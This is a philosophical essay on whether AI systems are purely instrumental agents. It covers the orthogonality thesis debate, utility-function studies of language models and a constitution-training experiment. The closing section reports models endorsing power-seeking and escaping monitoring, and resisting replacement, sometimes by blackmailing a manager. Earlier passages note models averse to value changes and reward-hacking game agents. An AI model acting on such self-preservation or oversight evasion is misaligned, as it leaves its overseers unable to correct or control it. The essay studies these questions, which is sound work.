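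Ward and colleagues then tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another case, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would first have to say "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

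These exchanges were illustrative and did not measure how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way. In one that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The test cannot show which explanation of a change in behaviour is correct.

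Even a perfect version of the test would show only that an agent takes means to its ends. The collector and the retired teacher would both pass, since both would stop bidding for a stamp if someone gave it to them.

### Can a maximiser respond to norms?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms, however capable they become. The main target is language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a single score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

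In Sarma's view, a system can be governed by norms only if it treats some boundaries as absolute, rather than trading them against other things, and has an alarm that stops it when it is about to cross one. The alarm cannot be the result of reasoning, because faulty reasoning might not detect its own fault, and any further process that checked the alarm would need checking too. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes people pull their hands off a hot stove.

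Sarma argues that an optimiser can't treat anything as non-negotiable. It puts everything on one scale, so if accuracy is worth 100 points, it will give accuracy up for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction. It also can't stop on the grounds that it must not go on, because it stops only if stopping scores highest. Sarma thinks a filter that blocks forbidden answers doesn't help, because then something outside the system is controlling it.

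To treat killing as absolutely forbidden, the stamp program could first discard every plan with more than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and then choose the remaining plan that yields the most stamps. This would work better than giving killing infinite negative utility, because almost any action, even walking to the post office, has some tiny chance of leading to a death and would therefore have the same infinitely bad expected utility. Sarma replies to similar proposals that a threshold shows where the supposedly absolute boundary stops applying. But people who would never kill anyone still drive to auctions, despite the small risk of causing a death, so their boundaries also need thresholds of some sort.

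A more serious problem for the argument comes from Sarma's own account of human beings. Sarma limits the claim to systems whose every step is "exhaustively determined" by maximising an objective, and holds that people are not like this. Evolution selected human brains for their effects on reproduction, but those brains do not calculate how to reproduce as much as possible, and they may include a mechanism that stops people at a moral boundary. A trained language model can be described in the same way. Training kept the settings that produced high-scoring answers, but the finished model writes an ordinary answer by picking one word or part of a word at a time from the probabilities it has learned, and it need not calculate any reward. The argument does not rule out that training produced a similar mechanism in the model, as evolution may have in people.

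Sarma would answer that anything training produces is only a strong tendency, and cites prompts that get models to do things they normally refuse to do. But people also give way under pressure, and Sarma treats their lapses as failures to use an ability they have. Whether a language model has such an ability depends on how it works inside, and we can't settle this just by knowing how developers trained it.

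Sarma's conditions also differ from the ability the collector lacks. An alarm that halted any plan to kill would stop the stamp program from killing the owner of the last stamp, but the program still could not assess whether stamps were worth having. Conversely, the retired teacher might give up stamps for the piano after weighing the two, without treating any boundary as absolute. So even if Sarma is right about optimisers, an inability to respond to norms in this sense would not make a system purely instrumental.

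### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers have tested whether a utility function fits the choices of language models, since the models have no stored one to look up. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to the answers, allowing for random variation, and checked how well it predicted other answers.

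The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes contained a cycle, in which a model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

These results concern consistency, so they mostly support the reading on which utilities summarise preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models reason from goals. In 20 scenarios, they asked models about starting situations that made good or bad results more likely. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave each starting situation matched the value of the likely results. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by saying that hard work made a promotion less likely. In open-ended questions, such as which painting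 to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The stamp program would avoid such changes because they would lead to fewer stamps. But a mother who can assess her ends may also hate the thought of no longer loving her children, so we can't tell from this aversion which kind of agent a model is. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

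The researchers changed one small model's preferences by training it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. This training resembles the collector's fever because the model need not weigh any reason for the change in its preferences.

Critics doubt that one utility function summarises a language model's preferences well. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, using a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. Suppose a model picks x over y, and y over z, at least half the time. If its choices reflect a single ranking plus independent noise, the rate at which it picks x over z should be at least as high as either of those rates. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed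 a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every pairing of a model with a task, the violations were too large for noise around one ranking to explain. Significant inconsistency remained when the researchers kept the question's wording and the order of the options fixed.

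A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new answers better than a single one. For the car dilemmas, predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took the equivalent of almost five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of people leaves a model with many perspectives, and that a given answer may come from one of them. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a single set of final ends in such a model.

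Their evidence for this is mixed. In eight of the 28 pairings, practically all the weight fell on one ranking. The method also found about three rankings in DeepSeek-R1's answers about which of two cities has more people, and those differences can hardly reflect different values. The largest model they tested has 35 billion parameters, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found the most consistency in much larger models.

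*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested choices between nearer and later rewards in 30 models, and found that the order of the options affected the answers. In the Claude family, the effect was largest when the later reward was 20 to 50 years away. Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed order effects. They think a model that always answers "A" when forced to choose is expressing indifference, because their utility functions fitted better when they treated such answers as ties.

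Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between the estimates for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that Ford and colleagues conclude no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. But a model might describe someone else's preferences inconsistently while having consistent preferences of its own.

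A utility function can also be too easy to find. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that when a model must answer with a single token, the basic unit of text it produces, its rule for choosing has the same form as a standard economic model of choice. Researchers can therefore read the scores it gives the options as utilities, and on this measure every model in the sample was averse to risk. But the scores take this form whatever the model has learned. They represent a stable ranking only if an option keeps roughly the same score when the alternatives change, and the inconsistencies Chawla and colleagues found suggest that it often does not. The measure also covers only the preference a model has before it reasons.

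### Would a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

If the stamp collector could win a stamp by writing a good essay, it would write the best essay it could. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, put seven models in a similar position, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities. Utilities fitted to these preferences predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

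Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The models could do better work, since their work beat their normal work 76.8% of the time when the instructions urged a strong effort. They also responded to some consequences. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done under instructions that named no sponsor or cause.

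Offering a preferred outcome did no better than offering nothing, which counts against the objection that the low-ranked outcomes were often good too, since saving fewer lives is still worth an effort. A model might also doubt that any sponsor exists, though harmful causes lowered the quality of its work under the same kind of instructions. The simplest explanation is that the rankings describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, not ends the models act to achieve. If so, they give us little reason to call the models purely instrumental agents, since such an agent has to act on its ends.

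None of these experiments tests whether a model can give up an end because of a reason against it. To test that, researchers would need to find an end that a model reliably pursues across many tasks. They could then give the model a sound objection to pursuing that end and an equally forceful but unsound one, and check whether only the sound objection changed the model's later behaviour. Neither objection would change what the stamp program did, unless it affected the expected number of stamps.

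## 2012 to 2026: can any final goal be combined with high intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any final goal, or final end, could go with more or less any level of intelligence. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a program that only tries to get as many stamps as possible need not lose interest in stamps as it becomes cleverer. An artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like these than one with human values.

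The orthogonality thesis takes its name from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

### What the thesis claims

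Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be brilliant at planning either way. Even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational being who understands them, a machine could be unable to understand these facts and still plan better than any human.

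A Kantian can therefore accept the thesis. Korsgaard could say that the stamp program follows no norms and is not a rational agent, and still agree that engineers could build it and that it might kill the owner of the last stamp, whether or not the killing counts as an action. O'Connell could likewise deny that the program really thinks about means. But Bostrom allows for systems so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs and desires, so to refute him O'Connell would have to show that no such system could reliably *find* means.

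The thesis is also weaker in another way, because it concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, not whether the agent could assess them. Suppose every intelligent being could reconsider its final ends, and a few did so and chose collecting stamps. High intelligence could then be combined with an interest in stamps even though no purely instrumental agent existed. So the thesis could be true without supporting the argument from possibility against constitutivism.

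The thesis also doesn't establish which goals intelligent machines are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people treat the thesis as more than a claim about what is possible, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a machine whatever goal we liked.

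### Could anyone build such a machine?

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, compares the thesis with Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. He considers the thesis narrower, because "intelligence" and "final goals" are less loaded terms than "reason" and "morality". If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, then no amount of intelligence could produce a new motive just by producing new beliefs. But Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An intelligent machine might never form those beliefs, or might have a desire that outweighed them.

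Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if we take it literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent could not function, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

His first argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal we give it. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent with similar power to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue a given goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to succeed. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe.

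The argument is persuasive about what machines could do, but less so about their final ends. Armstrong suggests that the society's motive might be a threat of destruction. People who collected stamps because a tyrant would otherwise kill them would be very good at it, but stamps would not be their final end. Armstrong counts a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and this test doesn't distinguish collecting stamps for their own sake from collecting them to stay alive. It is good enough for predicting danger, but not for identifying a purely instrumental agent.

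Armstrong also argues from the variety of human motives. There have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who ate parts of themselves. If even one person has had a certain goal, he thinks, anyone able to build a machine as intelligent as a human could probably give it that goal. This argument supports the thesis without relying on purely instrumental agents, because most people with strange goals can question them. He also points out that programmers who write a utility function into a machine can replace it with another without changing how the machine plans. That argument does rely on a machine that, like the stamp program, seems to be purely instrumental.

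### From bribing an opponent to questioning the game

The thesis is best known for its part in an argument that AI could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

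They think both premises are true but use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The first is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

Müller and Cannon also argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't save the argument. A being with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, just as a person who had grown up caring only about paperclips could, so the second premise becomes doubtful. A being with instrumental intelligence need not be dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any human and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing outside the game. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program, AlphaGo+++, that does consider the outside world. It can work out that it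 could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone, but supposedly it cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

The stamp collector suggests that the line isn't arbitrary. It thinks about trains, banks and murder because they affect its chances of completing the set, and the worth of the set doesn't affect those chances. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples fits this. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general changes only her means, and she need never ask whether the war is worth winning. A better example of reconsidering a goal is the adult who lets a small child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Even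 this may show only that the adult wants something else more than winning.

Müller and Cannon's argument depends on the premise that an agent able to question all its means must also be able to question its final ends. A purely instrumental agent that could think about banks, power supplies and human psychology would refute this premise. They could fairly reply that nobody has yet built such an agent, and that humans, the only general intelligences we know well, can question both their means and their final ends.

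In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and that he can hardly think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, the Go program can consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but rejects it because "better" to this program means winning more games.

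This last step is a mistake. A program that had read human books would know that people don't use "better" to mean "more games of Go won". It could agree that keeping promises is better in the ordinary sense and still not keep them. Leonard Dung makes this improved reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and have no interest in acting on them.

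### Working out what a goal means

The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is not fully specified. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers could not answer every question like this in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was. But learning seems to need a standard of success. If the machine has one, that standard looks like its real final goal, and if it has none, any change it makes to its goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

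He thinks coherence offers a way out. The machine can look for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs and the rest of what it wants, and coherence is too formal to count as another goal. Petersen then tries to get from coherence to ethics in several steps:

1. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Sharon Street describes Hortense, who has the same indifference as Parfit's man. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, knows that she will refuse to go when the day comes, and may have to hire thugs to drag her there.
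2. Software can copy itself, so a machine will find no sharp line between its own future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goal.
3. The machine also carries on the goals of its designers. It should therefore ask what they wanted paperclips for, and make only useful ones.
4. The designers' goals have similar connections with other people's. The machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

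The third step is the weakest. The stamp collector's interest in stamps came from an uncle's album, but it could learn what the uncle hoped the album would do for it and still not care about his hopes. A machine might study its designers only to learn what they meant by "paperclip". The second step doesn't help much either. A machine may value its copies because they will make paperclips, but that doesn't make it care about anyone who won't make them.

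Petersen grants that his argument fails for a machine with a simple goal, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. The collector with its list of 214 stamps is the same kind of case. He does not claim that a purely instrumental agent is impossible, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. For complex goals, his argument depends on the premise that an agent cannot make its end precise without giving weight to other people's ends. A collector that followed dealers' usage about misprints without giving weight to the dealers' ends would be a small counterexample.

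Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that even technical descriptions don't fix a goal permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose eighteenth-century engineers had built a machine to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Once the machine learned that there was no phlogiston, it would have to decide whether to give up or to do what the engineers would have wanted if they had known better. Totschnig concludes that we can't predict how a machine that learns will eventually interpret its instructions.

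This is a good reason to distrust goals that look precise. But a purely instrumental agent can learn that its goal means something unexpected, or that nothing could satisfy it. If the collector found out that number 214 was a printer's hoax, it would learn that it could never complete the set, but this wouldn't show it that collecting the set was a waste of a life.

### Would a clever agent keep a goal it could not justify?

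Totschnig mainly argues against the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal. Defenders of that claim reason much as the stamp program did when it kept its goal instead of switching to coins. Totschnig answers that a general intelligence would understand that a goal is pointless without some value behind it, so it would not pursue just any goal people gave it. He expects its goals to change whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. If he is right, we need not fear a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but we also can't expect a superintelligent servant to stay loyal forever.

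Of the challenges to orthogonality, Totschnig's depends most directly on a premise about agency. He assumes that an agent which understands why goals need justifying will want its own goal justified. A purely instrumental agent with a general understanding of the world would be a counterexample. To rule out such an agent, Totschnig, like Korsgaard, needs an argument that any creature able to assess its evidence must also be able to assess its desires.

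He is right, though, that the claim he attacks is too strong. Its defenders assume that an agent judges every change of goal only by its present goal. Such an agent cannot drop that goal because of an objection to it, so they have already assumed that the agent is purely instrumental. The retired teacher is rational, yet she considers taking up the piano without judging it by how many stamps it would bring her.

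The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason never had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. By the same reasoning, a woman who gave up stamp collecting for the piano never collected stamps for their own sake, which is hard to believe. Häggström later admitted that his answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is partly what the dispute is about.

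He also reports an intermediate position suggested by Armstrong. If a machine's goal can change as the machine reflects, there may be many goals it could settle on, only one, or some number in between. In the last case, some goals would not survive reflection but several very different ones would. Intelligence would then rule out more goals than Bostrom thinks, without leading every machine to morality.

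### Knowing that killing is wrong

Superintelligence would guarantee good behaviour only if three claims were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that all three claims are true. He still gives the combination some probability, which he thinks lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

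Each part has serious defenders. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation with it. But Dung thinks that internalism gives no protection against a dangerous machine. A professor of ethics might say all the right things about lying and still lie whenever it suits him. Internalists accept that such a man could exist, but they say he isn't sincerely judging that lying is wrong, because he lacks the motivation that goes with such a judgment. Similarly, if a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment.

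Dung's position requires only that an agent could have moral skill without moral motivation, as a clever purely instrumental agent would. His opponents would have to show that no agent could. Dung also discusses Peter Railton's more modest suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, so that a system that failed at one would also do badly at the other. This suggestion is about how learning normally goes, so showing that a purely instrumental agent was possible would not refute it, though finding that such agents were easy to train would count against it.

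Dung thinks current AI methods favour orthogonality. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to do whatever earns the most reward, and researchers can choose almost any reward. Some programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing a video game as its designers intended. Dung treats the reward as the system's final goal, but in his undemanding sense, having a goal only requires showing a certain pattern of behaviour. Training may select a system for earning reward without making reward its end, just as evolution selected human brains for reproduction without making reproduction people's final goal. Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce the broad abilities a superintelligence would need.

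In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), John Hooker reaches a much more hopeful conclusion by defining action strictly. He counts behaviour as an action only if we can explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by its causes, so a mosquito's bite and a man's hiccup are not actions. A household robot acts if it leaves the dishes unwashed because its joints are rusty and a mechanic has told it to avoid water. The robot's reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent.

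Hooker thinks that unethical reasons never explain an action. Suppose someone lies just because it is convenient. If that justifies his lie, it justifies lying for anyone in the same position. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve his purpose. Hooker infers that the liar is adopting a policy and rejecting it at once, so his reasons don't explain what he does, and his lie is not an action. On this view, a truly autonomous machine is ethical because it acts on reasons. Hooker applies similar reasoning to interference with other agents, but he is not certain that Gewirth's argument about what agents owe one another extends beyond human beings.

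Hooker's premise is that only ethical reasons can explain behaviour, and the stamp collector is a plain counterexample. "It wanted the stamp, and the owner would not sell" explains the killing well, whether or not the collector could approve of everyone acting the same way. Hooker could reserve the word "action" for ethical conduct, much as the internalist reserves "moral judgment" for sincere judgments. But then we could call a machine autonomous only once we knew that it was ethical, so learning that it was autonomous would not reassure its owner any further. Hooker says that we may lock up a robot that smashes the furniture, because its unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency.

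### Machines that can judge their ends

If intelligence doesn't produce good ends, designers might try to build in the ability that the stamp collector lacks. Wright and Sparks proposed in 2023 that machines should respond to reasons about ends as well as means. Such a machine might see that no set of stamps is worth a life, but it might also conclude that its makers' plans for it were not worth carrying out.

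Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, studied a related danger by training language models using three "constitutions", or lists of principles. The first described a virtuous agent in the tradition of Aristotle, which pursues excellence in projects that suit its abilities, values honesty and justice, and needs autonomy and a sense of its own worth. The second, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, described a subordinate agent whose goals are set by humans. The third described a helpful and harmless assistant in general terms. For each constitution, a language model criticised a set of answers and rewrote them to fit the principles, and the researchers trained models on the rewritten answers.

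They ran three tests of what they call existential risk:

- They asked models whether they would endorse 779 statements about such things as gaining power or escaping human monitoring.
- In 50 scenarios, another model played a user who pressed the trained model to give something up, such as computing power or the freedom to act without approval.
- In 240 office scenarios, the trained model read staff emails announcing, for instance, that a better model would replace it. The researchers recorded how often it acted against the decision.

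Separately, they tested whether the models would help with weapons, misinformation and other harmful or illegal activities.

The virtuous models endorsed more of the risky statements than the other models at every level of training, and the subordinate models endorsed the fewest. The virtuous models also resisted more than the subordinate ones in the conversations and the office scenarios. But the subordinate models were the most willing to help with ordinary misuse. When the researchers gave further training in virtue to a model that already had the generic safety training, it endorsed more risky statements but became no more willing to help with misuse. Further training in subordination had the opposite effect on both.

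Models unsurprisingly resist interference after training on a constitution that praises autonomy. More surprisingly, the difference appeared even when the training questions covered only helpfulness and ordinary safety, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet, and never mentioned power or shutdown. But "existential risk" is a strong term for what the tests measured. In the office scenarios, a model counted as acting against a decision whether it blackmailed a manager or merely argued or asked for reconsideration. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that they measured dispositions that would make a very capable AI more independent of human control, not what it would do with that independence.

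The experiments also don't show that the virtuous models could assess their ends. Training might have given them a fixed attachment to autonomy, which they defended without assessing it. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to stay in existence and to keep that goal, so purely instrumental agents would resist control too. The stamp program would object to a replacement that meant fewer stamps, and would change its mind only if offered more. A machine that could judge its ends might accept a good justification for replacing it, but its makers would then have to rely on its judgment of what counted as good. A subordinate machine would obey without any justification, even if a collector ordered it to kill the owner of the last stamp.
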